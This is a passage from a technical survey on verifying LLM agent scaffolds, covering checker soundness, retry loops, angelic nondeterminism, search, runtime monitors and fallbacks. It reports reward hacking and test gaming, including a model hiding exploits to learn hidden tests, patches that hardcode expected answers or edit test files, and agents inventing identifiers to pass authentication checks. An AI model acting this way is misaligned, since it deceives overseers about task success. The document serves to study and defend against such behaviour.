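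Some incorrect answers may fool every checker of a given kind. If 2% of incorrect answers do, then with δ = 0.1 at least 15.3% of accepted answers are wrong, no matter how many checks are run. Han recommends using a different kind of evidence, such as output from a different model family or an external tool, instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

Two results suggest that such blind spots are common. Iyengar reports that a third of the incorrect answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. In *Verification Trap* (2026), tests written by a model were used to choose among 64 candidate solutions to programming tasks. When the task description contained a false premise, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often they led to a wrong choice even though a correct solution was available. On another benchmark, the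 extra tests reduced these errors modestly. A model that has accepted a false premise tends to leave out the test cases that would expose it.

### One output is enough

The 2% figure describes the mistakes of one particular model. An arbitrary model could return any incorrect output that the checker accepts, even on its first call. With a deterministic checker, sound acceptance therefore holds for every model only if the checker accepts no incorrect output.

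For most test suites, there is a patch that passes every test without completing the task. It can compare its input with the values in the tests, return the expected answers for those, and do nothing useful otherwise. Adding more tests does not rule out such a patch unless they cover every input.

A patch can also attack the checker, for example by editing the test files or by making the test program exit early and report success. The scaffold can block such attacks by restoring the original tests before each run and computing the verdict outside the process that runs the patch. The proof of sound acceptance depends on this protection because it assumes that the model cannot replace the checker.

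Failure messages can also help a model cheat. The repair agent copies them into its log, and a message such as "expected 42, got 41" reveals the value needed to pass the test. This helps an honest model find its mistake, but it also helps any model write a patch that satisfies only the tests. A scaffold can hold back a second set of tests and run them once, after the visible ones pass. If the hidden tests fail, the scaffold should stop with an error, because each retry would reveal a little about them.

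### Time horizons with and without cheating

The research organization METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

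| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The lowest figure also depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, since an undetected cheating attempt still counts as a success.

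All three estimates come from the same evaluation and differ only in how METR scored the cheating. A scaffold that relied on the automatic score would in effect use the third row. Assuming fairness or a minimum chance of success, one could prove that such a scaffold eventually accepts something, but the proof would still hold if every acceptance came from an exploit.

### Correct work that fails the check

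A checker can also reject correct work. If τ is zero for a task, even a model that writes a correct patch on every call never gets one accepted. Fairness and a minimum chance of success must therefore apply to outputs that are both correct and acceptable to the checker. If only incorrect outputs can pass, any merge that retrying produces will be wrong.

Two audits by OpenAI show how often this happens in tests that people have already reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues, which engineers had screened for unfair tests in 2024. OpenAI audited the 138 issues that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

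- 35.5% had tests that demand a particular implementation, so correct patches fail.
- 18.8% had tests for behavior that the task description does not mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one issue, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests load. In another, the tests check all three bugs that the original human patch fixed, but the description covers only one.

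The 59.4% figure applies only to the set of issues OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. It corresponds to about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. On these 82 issues, a retry loop uses its attempts on patches that may already be correct, and the model sees correct patches marked as wrong in the loop's log.

A model that knows about the tests can get a patch past such a checker. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software being patched, so whether its patch was accepted depended partly on what it had seen in training.

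OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

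Some tests rejected correct work, and others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes and others good guesses at unstated requirements, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

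### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Sound acceptance | Eventual acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | for any model, relative to a formal specification | the model must find a proof as well as a correct result |
| Test suite | only for the behavior that the tests cover | fails if the tests demand something unstated |
| Second model | an estimated error rate on ordinary answers | depends on both models |
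| Human reviewer | a bound on errors, if somebody can justify one | the reviewer must reply and apply a consistent standard |

A proof checker comes closest to meeting the soundness premise. In Aksu's terms, its false acceptance rate is zero, so a single acceptance is enough. "Correct" then means "meets the specification", and someone still has to get the specification right. If the model writes the specification, it can write one that is trivially true, as happened with the empty list of tool calls in Moon and Varshney's experiments. In the pipeline that Dantas and colleagues analyze, soundness comes from the formal verifier, and the 4/δ theorem concerns only eventual acceptance.

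Asking a second model to judge the same answer repeatedly can reduce random errors. Lu shows that if a checker accepts each correct answer with probability at least 2/3 and each incorrect one with probability at most 1/3, the majority of N independent verdicts is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is below 1% for N = 83. This bound doesn't cover an incorrect answer that fools the judge nine times in ten, and a majority vote accepts such an answer almost every time. Iyengar finds that voting among judges lowers the attainable share of correct answers on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Lu notes that a learned judge needs its own evidence of soundness, which repeated agreement does not provide.

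Some systems combine several kinds of checker. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, check some conditions with formal logic, some with ordinary code and some with a model as judge. The guarantee for each condition is therefore only as strong as the checker that decides it.

Human reviewers can notice faults that tests miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 patches written by agents. The study adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. After that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, so half is not an estimate of f. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

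The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. OpenAI found a much higher rate, but it had selected issues that a model often failed.

Human review can provide a guarantee against an adaptive model if each check has a known limit on its error rate. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks the evidence for a claim piece by piece. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check, as the person actually carries it out, passes a false claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/ε. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most ε, however the model adapts its answers.

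If q is 0.2, three passed checks give a score of 125, which is enough for ε = 1%. Justifying q is hard because it has to hold for the most misleading evidence the model could offer. A separate theorem gives a minimum chance of accepting a true claim within a fixed number of rounds, if enough evidence can accumulate. If a scaffold submits up to ten patches for review this way, the 1% limits sum, so the chance that the reviewer accepts any incorrect patch is at most 10%.

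## Assuming the model picks a good answer when one exists

The angelic assumption is that a model call returns a suitable output whenever one exists. It applies to a single call, whereas fairness and a minimum chance of success are assumptions about many attempts. Nobody expects a real language model to meet it, but it is useful for testing whether a scaffold would work with a perfect model, and search can make it partly true.

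### Two rules for reasoning backwards

To prove that a program reaches a goal, one can start at the goal and work back through the program. Suppose the next step is a model call, and let Q(o) mean that the system is certain to reach the goal once the call has returned o. Before the call, the goal is certain

- with an arbitrary model, if Q(o) holds for every output o;
- with an angelic model, if Q(o) holds for some output o.

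Suppose a repair agent may call the model only once. Q is true of a good patch, because the scaffold will run the tests and merge it. Q is false of a bad patch or malformed text, because no calls remain. The "every" rule therefore fails and the "some" rule succeeds, and both results stay the same if the agent is allowed ten calls.

In the six-state game, the angelic assumption lets the scaffold's player choose the move from *asking*. One edge from *asking* leads to *testing a good patch*, so *asking* enters the attractor at layer three and the agent merges within three steps, a bound that fairness could not provide.

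If the model makes every choice in the system, angelic success is the same as EF *merged*. The two differ when somebody else also chooses. Suppose a user wants dates in either the British or the American format, and the scaffold requests the patch before asking which. An EF check passes because in one possible run the patch matches the user's answer. The angelic rule requires a single patch that suits both answers, because the model makes the best choice available but cannot see the future. No such patch exists, so the proof fails, which shows that the scaffold requests the patch too early. If the scaffold asks the user first, the rule requires only a suitable patch for each answer, and the proof succeeds.

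### From Floyd to executable choice

Robert Floyd described programs of this kind in *Nondeterministic Algorithms* (1967). The programmer writes the algorithm as if it always chose correctly. A mechanical translation then produces an ordinary program that tries the options and backtracks when one fails.

Ralph-Johan Back and Joakim von Wright put both kinds of choice into the refinement calculus, a theory for deriving programs from specifications. They treat each statement as a function that takes a goal and returns the condition that must hold beforehand. Running a program becomes a game between an angel, who wants to reach the goal, and a demon, who doesn't. A player with no available option loses whatever the goal is, so the angel always succeeds if the demon gets stuck.

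Lecture slides from the University of Washington show a solver for logical constraints searching for an input that makes a program violate its specification, and then searching for choices that make the program satisfy it. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* (Bodík, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) builds a programming method on the second use. Programmers write `choose` where they do not yet know how to compute a value, and the system searches for values that let the program run safely on a given input. If there are none, the unfinished program is already wrong. Otherwise, the values may suggest how to write the missing code.

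For a scaffold, this test amounts to the EF check that a merge is reachable. But Bodík and colleagues use `choose` only during development, and their finished program is deterministic. An agent keeps calling its model after release, so its success still depends on the model choosing well.

### The layers of Lean4Agent

Wang and colleagues apply the angelic assumption to whole workflows. One of their software repair workflows has five steps: explore the repository, reproduce the bug, fix it, verify the fix and submit the patch. Lean4Agent describes such a workflow in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and examines it in three layers.

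| Layer | What it checks | Example of a fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure, before any run | variables, types and connections between steps | a step reads results that stayed inside parallel branches |
| 2. Meaning, before any run | whether earlier steps establish what each step needs | a step expects page numbers that the previous step never supplies |
| 3. Trajectory, after a run | whether the steps did what layer 2 assumed | the agent treats a fix as verified although tests still fail |

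In layer 2, every step has a precondition and a postcondition. The central assumption, called *LLMExec*, is that if a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step so that its postcondition becomes true. The checker starts with the known facts about the workflow's inputs. For each step in order, it checks that the known facts imply the precondition, then adds the postcondition to those facts.

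If a sequence of steps passes this check and the assumption is true, there is a possible run in which every step does its job. The check does not show that any actual run will succeed. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, only 59% of runs would get through all of them. Wang and colleagues similarly claim only that a workflow that passes is self-contained under the stated assumptions. They add that a workflow that fails may still produce correct answers.

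In their experiments, workflows that passed layer 2 solved more tasks than workflows that failed it, but still left many unsolved. On 50 hard issues from SWE-bench Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.27% on average across five models, and the failing ones solved 43.47%. On 100 questions about research papers, the averages were 36.60% and 27.53%. Each average covers only three workflows, but a separate repair experiment supports the result. One failing workflow ran its steps without access to the earlier conversation. Restoring that access made the workflow pass layer 2 and raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 62%.

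A workflow can also satisfy its postconditions without completing its task, because many postconditions are weak. In one run on a Django issue, the verification step's postcondition had five parts. Four were markers that layer 3 does not test, and the fifth required the evidence of verification to be a non-empty string. It was, so Lean accepted the postcondition even though two tests had failed. A further check against the test results caught the error.

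Across the 12 workflows in the main experiments, a language model wrote 1,460 conditions for 165 steps. Lean or an external program can check 1,302 of them (89%), and the other 158 need a language model to judge them. Wang and colleagues reviewed all the conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes, but correcting them changed none of the pass or fail results. The Django example shows that a condition can be easy to check and still capture little of the task.

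### When no suitable output exists

The angelic assumption is most dangerous when someone writes it as a postcondition that no output can satisfy. Suppose a patch only has to set a timeout, and one test requires at least `lo` seconds while another allows at most `hi`. The scaffold's author assumes that the model returns a value that passes both tests, but no such value exists if `lo > hi`. A separate tool, `Delete`, may remove files only from the workspace, `/work/`.

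```
method {:extern} AskForTimeout(lo: int, hi: int)
  returns (t: int)
  ensures lo <= t <= hi

method {:extern} Delete(path: string)
  requires "/work/" <= path

method Repair()
{
  var t := AskForTimeout(60, 30);
  Delete("/home/ana/thesis.txt");
}
```

For strings, `<=` means "is a prefix of", so `Delete` requires a path that starts with `/work/`. The path in `Repair` does not, but Dafny still accepts the method. After the call, Dafny assumes that t is at least 60 and at most 30. No number satisfies both, and a contradiction implies every statement, including the false one that the thesis is in the workspace. When the program runs, the model returns some number, perhaps 45, and the scaffold deletes the file.

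The angelic rule would not have allowed this, because if no output leads to the goal, "for some output" is false and the proof fails. With the postcondition, the verifier instead applies the rule that the goal is certain if Q(o) holds for every output o that satisfies the postcondition. If no output satisfies it, the rule's condition is true for any goal. In the refinement calculus, this is the case of a demon with no options.

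The remedy is to prove that a suitable output exists. If at least one output satisfies the postcondition, and every output that satisfies it leads to the goal, then some output leads to the goal, which is what the angelic rule requires. Here, adding `requires lo <= hi` to `AskForTimeout` is enough, since `lo` is then a suitable value. Dafny now rejects the call with 60 and 30. Dafny's statement `t :| lo <= t <= hi` also picks a value with a given property, and Dafny requires a proof that such a value exists.

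A common quick test is to write `assert false` after the call and see whether the verifier accepts it. This finds postconditions that are impossible for every input, but it can miss those that are impossible only for some inputs. If `lo` and `hi` come from a configuration file, Dafny rejects `assert false` because the limits may be compatible. Yet it would accept any code after the call, however harmful, that runs only when `lo` exceeds `hi`.

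It is easy to prove that a good answer exists when the condition concerns only the form of the reply, such as "a plan with at most 50 items", because a fixed example is enough. It is much harder for "a patch that passes the tests", since the obvious proof is the patch itself. The programmer can instead let the model report failure and require only that any patch it calls good passes the tests. A suitable output then always exists, but there is no longer a proof that the model will produce a working patch.

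Lean4Agent's printed axiom, *LLMExec*, is inconsistent. The paper describes it as an assumption about what the model can do, but the Lean version does not mention the model. It states that for any step and any context that satisfies the step's precondition, there is a context that satisfies the postcondition. If a step's precondition is always true and its postcondition is always false, the axiom implies a contradiction, which makes anything provable in Lean. For steps with achievable postconditions, the axiom is unnecessary, because one can prove that a suitable context exists.

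The contradiction does not undermine the reported experiments. The soundness proof that Wang and colleagues give for their example workflow does not use the axiom. Instead, Lean runs a program that compares conditions. A proof that used the axiom would be worthless unless someone had first shown that the postconditions were achievable.

### Search as a substitute for the angel

A scaffold can approximate the angelic model by sampling several outputs, following each one, and keeping a path that ends well. It needs a way to branch, a checker that recognises a good ending, and a way to return to an earlier point.

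*EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python framework that supplies the branching and backtracking. The programmer writes an ordinary agent as if the model's replies were always good. A `branchpoint()` statement before a model call marks a place the search can return to, and `record_score()` records how well a path is doing. The framework saves the program's variables at each branchpoint, so it can resume from any of them with a new reply. For the repair agent, the programmer would put a branchpoint before the model call and record whether the tests pass.

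EnCompass separates the agent's logic from the search strategy, so trying a new strategy means changing a few parameters. For an agent that translates Java code into Python, adding search took 75 new lines with EnCompass and 423 without it. *Oracular Programming* (2025) proposes a similar separation.

Floyd's backtracking tries every option, so with finitely many options it finds a successful path if there is one. EnCompass can only sample replies, because a model has too many possible ones to try them all, so its search can fail even when a good reply exists. The search therefore needs a minimum chance δ of a suitable reply at each branchpoint, in place of the angelic assumption. Like retrying, it also needs a reliable checker.

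With limits on branching and depth, the search stops for any model, provided that each call returns. Two details of EnCompass still matter for an adversarial model:

- Its `protect` function hides parsing errors by sampling again from the latest branchpoint. The limit on retries is optional, and without one a model that always returns malformed text keeps the search running forever.
- The search returns the result of the best path it found, which may be a path that failed. The caller has to compare the final score with a threshold, or it may treat the best of 64 failures as a success.

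### The price of branching

Suppose a task takes d steps, the search samples b replies at each branch point, and the checker can judge only finished attempts. The search tree then has bᵈ complete paths, and building it takes b + b² + … + bᵈ model calls. With b = 8, that is 72 calls for two steps and about 1.2 billion for ten.

Li and colleagues measured a two-step case on 60 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The agent asks the model to describe the rule, then to write code for it. The checker runs the code on the puzzle's worked examples. The table gives results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged over five runs.

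| Strategy | Model calls per puzzle, at most | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 24.0% | $2.85 |
| Best of 8 attempts | 16 | 36.3% | $22.76 |
| Best of 36 attempts | 72 | 38.7% | $95.98 |
| 8 descriptions, 8 programs for each | 72 | 38.3% | $88.69 |

Eight attempts used eight times as much compute as one and added 12 percentage points. Using about four times as much again added only two more points. If every puzzle had a 24% chance of success per attempt and the checker always picked the right answer, eight attempts would have solved 89%. The puzzles evidently differ in difficulty, as the tasks in the retry experiments did. The two strategies with 72 calls did equally well within the margin of error, so branching in the middle did not measurably help here.

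Branching partway through a task helps when the checker can also judge unfinished work. The search can sample eight replies for each step and continue from the best one, so ten steps take 80 calls. If half the replies at each step are good and the checker always recognises a good one, all ten steps succeed 96% of the time. However, a step may look good and lead nowhere. Beam search offers some protection against this by keeping several of the best partial results at each step, but it takes proportionally more calls.

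In the Java translation experiments, beam search over both whole files and single methods gave the best results. On the smallest repository (622 lines), it clearly beat most of the simpler strategies, but its lead over the runner-up could have been chance (p = 0.2). For each strategy, every doubling of the cost raised the score by about the same number of points. The repositories had few tests, so Li and colleagues scored each translation by comparing its outputs with the original's on inputs that the model had generated. These scores are weaker evidence of correct translation than results from an independent test suite would be.

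Search can also save money. On 40 hard programming problems, a search that repeatedly extended the highest-scoring attempt reached 38.1% for $0.51 per problem. An agent that kept revising a single attempt reached 38.2% for $0.74 per problem.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In an angelic program, a failed path has no lasting effects. An implementation by search has to ensure this, and copying the program's variables is not enough, because two branches that write to the same folder would overwrite each other's files. Li and colleagues therefore used the version-control system Git to keep the translation agent's branches separate. *TreeFlex* (2026) restores both the repository and the conversation to their saved state when an agent returns to an earlier point in a coding task. If the conversation had grown too long, however, the agent gets only summary cards and a shortened list of code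 changes, so the restored state may not be exact.

A search cannot undo an email, a payment or a command to a production server by restoring a saved state. Suppose an agent must email a customer and then update an account, and the update fails on seven of eight branches. If each branch sends the email, the customer receives eight messages, although the path the search returns contains only one. For the same reason, a safety rule has to hold on every branch the search tries, including those it discards.

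The simplest solution is to postpone such actions until the search has finished. The repair agent does this by testing patches on a scratch copy and merging a patch only if it passes. An agent cannot postpone an action whose result it needs to continue, such as deploying a service to learn whether it works. The search then has to commit to one branch and cannot go back if every continuation fails.

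Looking ahead before acting reduces this risk. *SmartPM* (2018), which concerns processes that must adapt while they run, describes a search operator in IndiGolog, a language for programming agents. Before taking a step, the interpreter checks that some way of completing the rest of the program would remain. Written out, a program p may move from situation s to s′, leaving p′ still to do, only if

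∃s\*. Do(p′, s′, s\*),

which means that p′ can run to completion from s′ and end in some situation s\*. The interpreter works this out from a formal description of what each action does, so it needs no real action for the check. If the description omits something, such as a customer who replies to the first email by cancelling the order, the agent can still reach a point from which no continuation succeeds.

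## Keeping safety proofs separate from progress assumptions

The proof of the merge rule doesn't use fairness, a minimum chance of success or the angelic assumption, so the rule holds even if all three are false of a real language model. Anyone who verifies a scaffold can keep its safety proofs independent of progress assumptions in the same way.

### Two theorems

The method is to prove two theorems with different premises. For the repair agent they are:

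- Safety: with an arbitrary model, every run satisfies G(*merged* → *passed*).
- Success: every run that satisfies a named progress assumption P also satisfies F *merged*.

The proof of success may use the safety theorem, but the proof of safety must not use the progress assumption P. If P is true, the agent merges a passing patch. If P is false, the user may get an error or wait forever, but the agent will not merge an untested patch. The separation can be checked by deleting P and running the verifier again. The safety proof should still pass, and the success proof should fail.

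*IronFleet* (Hawblitzel et al., 2015) is a precedent from distributed systems. It uses Dafny to verify a library that keeps copies of a service consistent across several machines, and a data store divided among machines. Here the adversary is the network, which may delay, drop, repeat or reorder messages. The safety proofs assume nothing about its timing, so the copies never give inconsistent answers, however slow the network is. For the replicated service, *IronFleet* also proves that a client who keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply. That proof needs timing assumptions, including that messages among a majority of working machines eventually arrive promptly. If they never do, clients may wait forever, but any answers they have received are still consistent.

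### "The model will eventually roll back"

Suppose a team changes the repair agent so that it merges each patch first and tests it afterward. If the tests fail, the scaffold prompts the model to undo the merge. A nightly job releases whatever code has been merged. The merge rule no longer holds, so the team adopts a weaker safety rule that no release contains a patch that failed the tests. They expect the model to undo bad merges eventually and write this down as a postcondition.

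```
method {:extern} AskForRollback() returns (undone: bool)
  ensures undone

method {:extern} Release(clean: bool)
  requires clean

method Nightly(passed: bool)
{
  var clean := passed;
  if !passed { clean := AskForRollback(); }
  Release(clean);
}
```

Here the scaffold computes `undone` by comparing the current code with the last good version. Dafny accepts the program, but when it runs with a model that returns malformed text, `undone` is false and the failing patch goes out that night.

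Assuming that the model eventually rolls back does not justify the postcondition, because a rollback three days later would satisfy that assumption. A machine-closed assumption could not have made the safety rule provable, so the postcondition must depend on a stronger one. It depends on the model rolling back before tonight's release, which a single log can disprove.

If we delete `ensures undone`, Dafny rejects the call to `Release`. Writing `if clean { Release(clean); }` instead makes the rule provable for every model. An uncooperative model can now hold up the release, so the theorem that a release eventually goes out needs the assumption about rollbacks. A better design has the scaffold restore the last good version itself, which requires no assumption about the model.

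### What a monitor can enforce

Many scaffolds enforce their rules with a monitor that inspects each action before it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor whose only power is to stop the run can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the steps taken so far, so if it stops a run after some finite sequence of steps, it rules out every run that begins with that sequence. A property that excludes runs only in this way is a safety property.

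Such a monitor cannot guarantee a merge. After forty failed attempts, it can either stop the repair agent, so no merge happens, or let it continue, and the model may keep failing forever.

A monitor that can act as well as stop the agent can enforce more requirements than one that can only stop it. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens. A monitor that can only stop the agent never has a reason to intervene, because the agent might still close an open file later. A monitor that can close files could do so itself when the agent finishes or runs out of steps. This works because ordinary code can close a file, but it wouldn't work for writing a good patch, which ordinary code can't do.

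### Agent-C and its two endings

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor that prompts the model for a different tool call when the proposed one breaks a rule. The rules can concern the order of calls, such as requiring a shop's agent to look up a customer's account before it reads an order. A constraint solver checks the proposed call and the record of earlier calls against the rules.

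Agent-C treats a record as compliant if some continuation of it would satisfy the rules. This is the closure from Alpern and Schneider's theorem, so each check enforces the safety part of a rule. For example, if a rule requires the agent to close any file it opens, Agent-C lets the run continue after the agent opens a file, because the agent could still close it. Agent-C checks the rest of the rule when the model ends the session. If ending the session satisfies every rule, the run ends in a safe state. If a file is still open, the run ends in an error state and the file stays open.

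Kamath and colleagues prove that if a record complies with the rules, it still complies after any tool call Agent-C returns, and that every run ending in the safe state complies with the rules. They do not prove that a run ends or that it reaches the safe state.

An arbitrary model can keep Agent-C running forever. At each step, the model gets a fixed number of tries to propose a compliant call. If they all fail, Agent-C calls a tool that only records an error message, and the next step begins with that message in the prompt. The published transition rules do not limit the number of steps, so a model that always proposes forbidden calls produces an endless series of error messages while the record stays compliant. Adding a step budget would prevent these endless runs.

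The solver can also hinder progress without affecting safety. The algorithm accepts a call only when the solver finds a valid continuation, so it rejects any call whose query times out, even if the call was harmless. In the experiments, the solver had two minutes per query.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed without breaking a rule.

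| Model | Retail, no monitor | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no monitor | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every run, including on extra tasks in which a customer tried to get the agent to break them. But the best model left a fifth of the retail tasks and more than half of the airline tasks unfinished.

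The 100% compliance rate carries over to newer models because it follows from the check, but the completion rates have to be measured again. Agent-C normally discards only the faulty part of a call and lets the model continue from there. When it instead had to request the whole call again from Qwen3-8B, retail completion fell from 42.1% to 36.5%, while compliance stayed at 100%.

### What happens after a block

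Rejecting a bad action helps complete the task only if the model then proposes a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) measured this on the same two τ-bench domains with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Enforcement stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 21% of blocks on the simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks.

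A block sends the run back to a state where the model chooses again, so each block is another place where the run can stall. If an agent recovered from each block independently with probability 0.21, it would get past two blocks 4.4% of the time and past three 0.9% of the time.

The low completion figures combine stalled runs with violations that enforcement missed. Sah found that models completed many tasks unsafely, mainly because they invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the same behavior as a loop in which the monitor blocks every invented identifier and the task never finishes. Such a loop would explain the stalls, but not the tasks that agents finished by breaking the rules.

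Missed violations require a better safety rule, and even Agent-C's example rule can miss them. Before the agent reads an order, the rule requires it to have looked up the account that owns the order by email address. The rule accepts any email address, including one the customer never gave, so a model that guesses the owner's address passes the check and the theorem still holds.

The survey rates its confidence in the verifier tax as very low, the lowest of its four grades, because the finding rests on a single study in a narrow domain without confidence intervals. As a possible explanation, it hypothesizes that conversations containing a refusal are rare in a model's training data, so that each block makes further mistakes more likely. Agent-C's results show that enforcement does not have to reduce completion. On the same benchmark, completion rose for every model in the table, though the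 models, the rules and the response to a violation all differed from Sah's.

Nguyen's *VerAct* also separates the model that proposes actions from a symbolic checker that decides on them. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraints. With guardrails that rely on generated code, they succeeded 15.4% of the time. Asking the models to verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. If the 80.1% rate applies to all the episodes, about 5,600 of them were unsuccessful.

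A strict checker can prevent a model from completing its task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) concerns checks that run before an action, such as testing whether every option in a shell command exists in the installed version of the program. It calls wrongly refusing a valid action recoverable, but this is true only if the model finds another valid action that the checker allows. If the checker refuses every action that could complete the task, no progress assumption about the model can guarantee completion.

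### Fallbacks

A fallback is a way to reach a final state without depending on the model. It is the only remedy that can produce a useful result even if the model never cooperates.

Suppose a faulty change has broken a service, and the repair agent has ten attempts to fix it. After the tenth failure, the scaffold restores the last version that passed the tests. The targets in the reachability game are now *merged* and *restored*, and the scaffold can force play into one of them from every state. Each layer of the attractor adds the states shown here, where "attempts left" is the number of remaining calls.

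| Layer | States added |
|---|---|
| 0 | merged, restored |
| 1 | passed, starting the fallback |
| 2 | testing a good patch; a failed attempt with none left |
| 3 | asking with one attempt left |
| 4 | a failed attempt with one left |
| 5 | asking with two attempts left |

The pattern continues, and the first asking state enters at layer 21, so the agent reaches a target within 21 steps with any model. The fallback guarantees the goal only because the user accepts the old version. If the user needs the new feature that broke the service, the fallback only ensures that the task fails in an orderly way.

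Sending the task to a maintainer keeps the original goal, since the maintainer can write the missing patch. But the maintainer is another player in the game. From the state *waiting for a maintainer*, one edge leads to a patch and another leads back to *waiting*, just as a malformed reply leads back to *asking*. We can prove for any model that every unsolved bug reaches the maintainers' queue, but proving that someone then fixes it requires an assumption about the maintainers.

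An assumption about how quickly people handle escalated tasks is often better to depend on than one about the model. An employer can require someone to handle each task within two working days and check whether this happens, whereas the author of a scaffold can usually only hope that the model is fair. The requirement must allow for volume, though. If an agent receives 200 tasks a day and sends 40 to people who can handle 30, the backlog grows by ten a day and people soon miss the deadline. An attacker who can make the model fail on every task can send all 200 to the queue.

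A fallback works with any model only if the scaffold starts it. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a customer demands a refund to a different account and has instructions not to let the agent transfer the case to a human. With Agent-C, the agent refused the refund and escalated the case. But Agent-C's rules allow a transfer only when the model requests it, so a model that gave in to the customer would never have escalated. A counter in the scaffold that triggers the transfer after a fixed number of blocked calls would remove the dependence on the model.

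The fallback also has to obey the safety rules. A repair script that merges without testing would break the merge rule, as could a maintainer with permission to skip the tests. The fallback must also work from whatever state the failed attempts left behind, which is easier if the model has only touched a scratch copy. A fallback written as an ordinary program with no model in it can have a proof of total correctness. The guarantee then depends on that program, the tools it calls and the machine it runs on.

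### Worst-case proofs and probabilistic contracts

Researchers disagree about how much to prove when the language model may behave arbitrarily. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, takes the strict position and treats the model as an adversary. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, with a list of the capabilities it may use, such as reading files in one folder. Metere analyzes the scripts separately and puts a typed gate between the model and the outside world. He proves that the gate blocks every request for a capability outside the list, "regardless of the LLM-side's behaviour".

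He acknowledges that his proofs leave the model free to refuse to act, but claims that a check at the end of each session catches this. The check compares changes in the outside world with the log of approved actions. If the model does nothing, both are empty, so the check passes. To detect an unfinished task, the check would also need a statement of what the task was.

The safety results have two other weaknesses. Metere's definition of containment counts every capability the model requests, even those the gate denies. An arbitrary model can always request something forbidden, so his theorem that the three layers together ensure containment is false as stated. It becomes plausible if containment counts only actions that take place. The theorem about scripts assumes a sound analyzer, but the published implementation searches scripts for text patterns by default, so it could miss an effect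 written in an unfamiliar way.

Metere calls proofs that a model behaves well on average "an additional reassurance, not a substitute". One reason is that the companies behind closed models do not reveal the probabilities that such a proof would need.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that yes-or-no proofs cannot cover a whole deployed system. They describe a care robot with three layers. The first checks the plan against instructions and policy, the second checks whether the surroundings are within the range the robot is approved for, and the third controls its movements. Each layer has a contract under which, if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a certain probability. That guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

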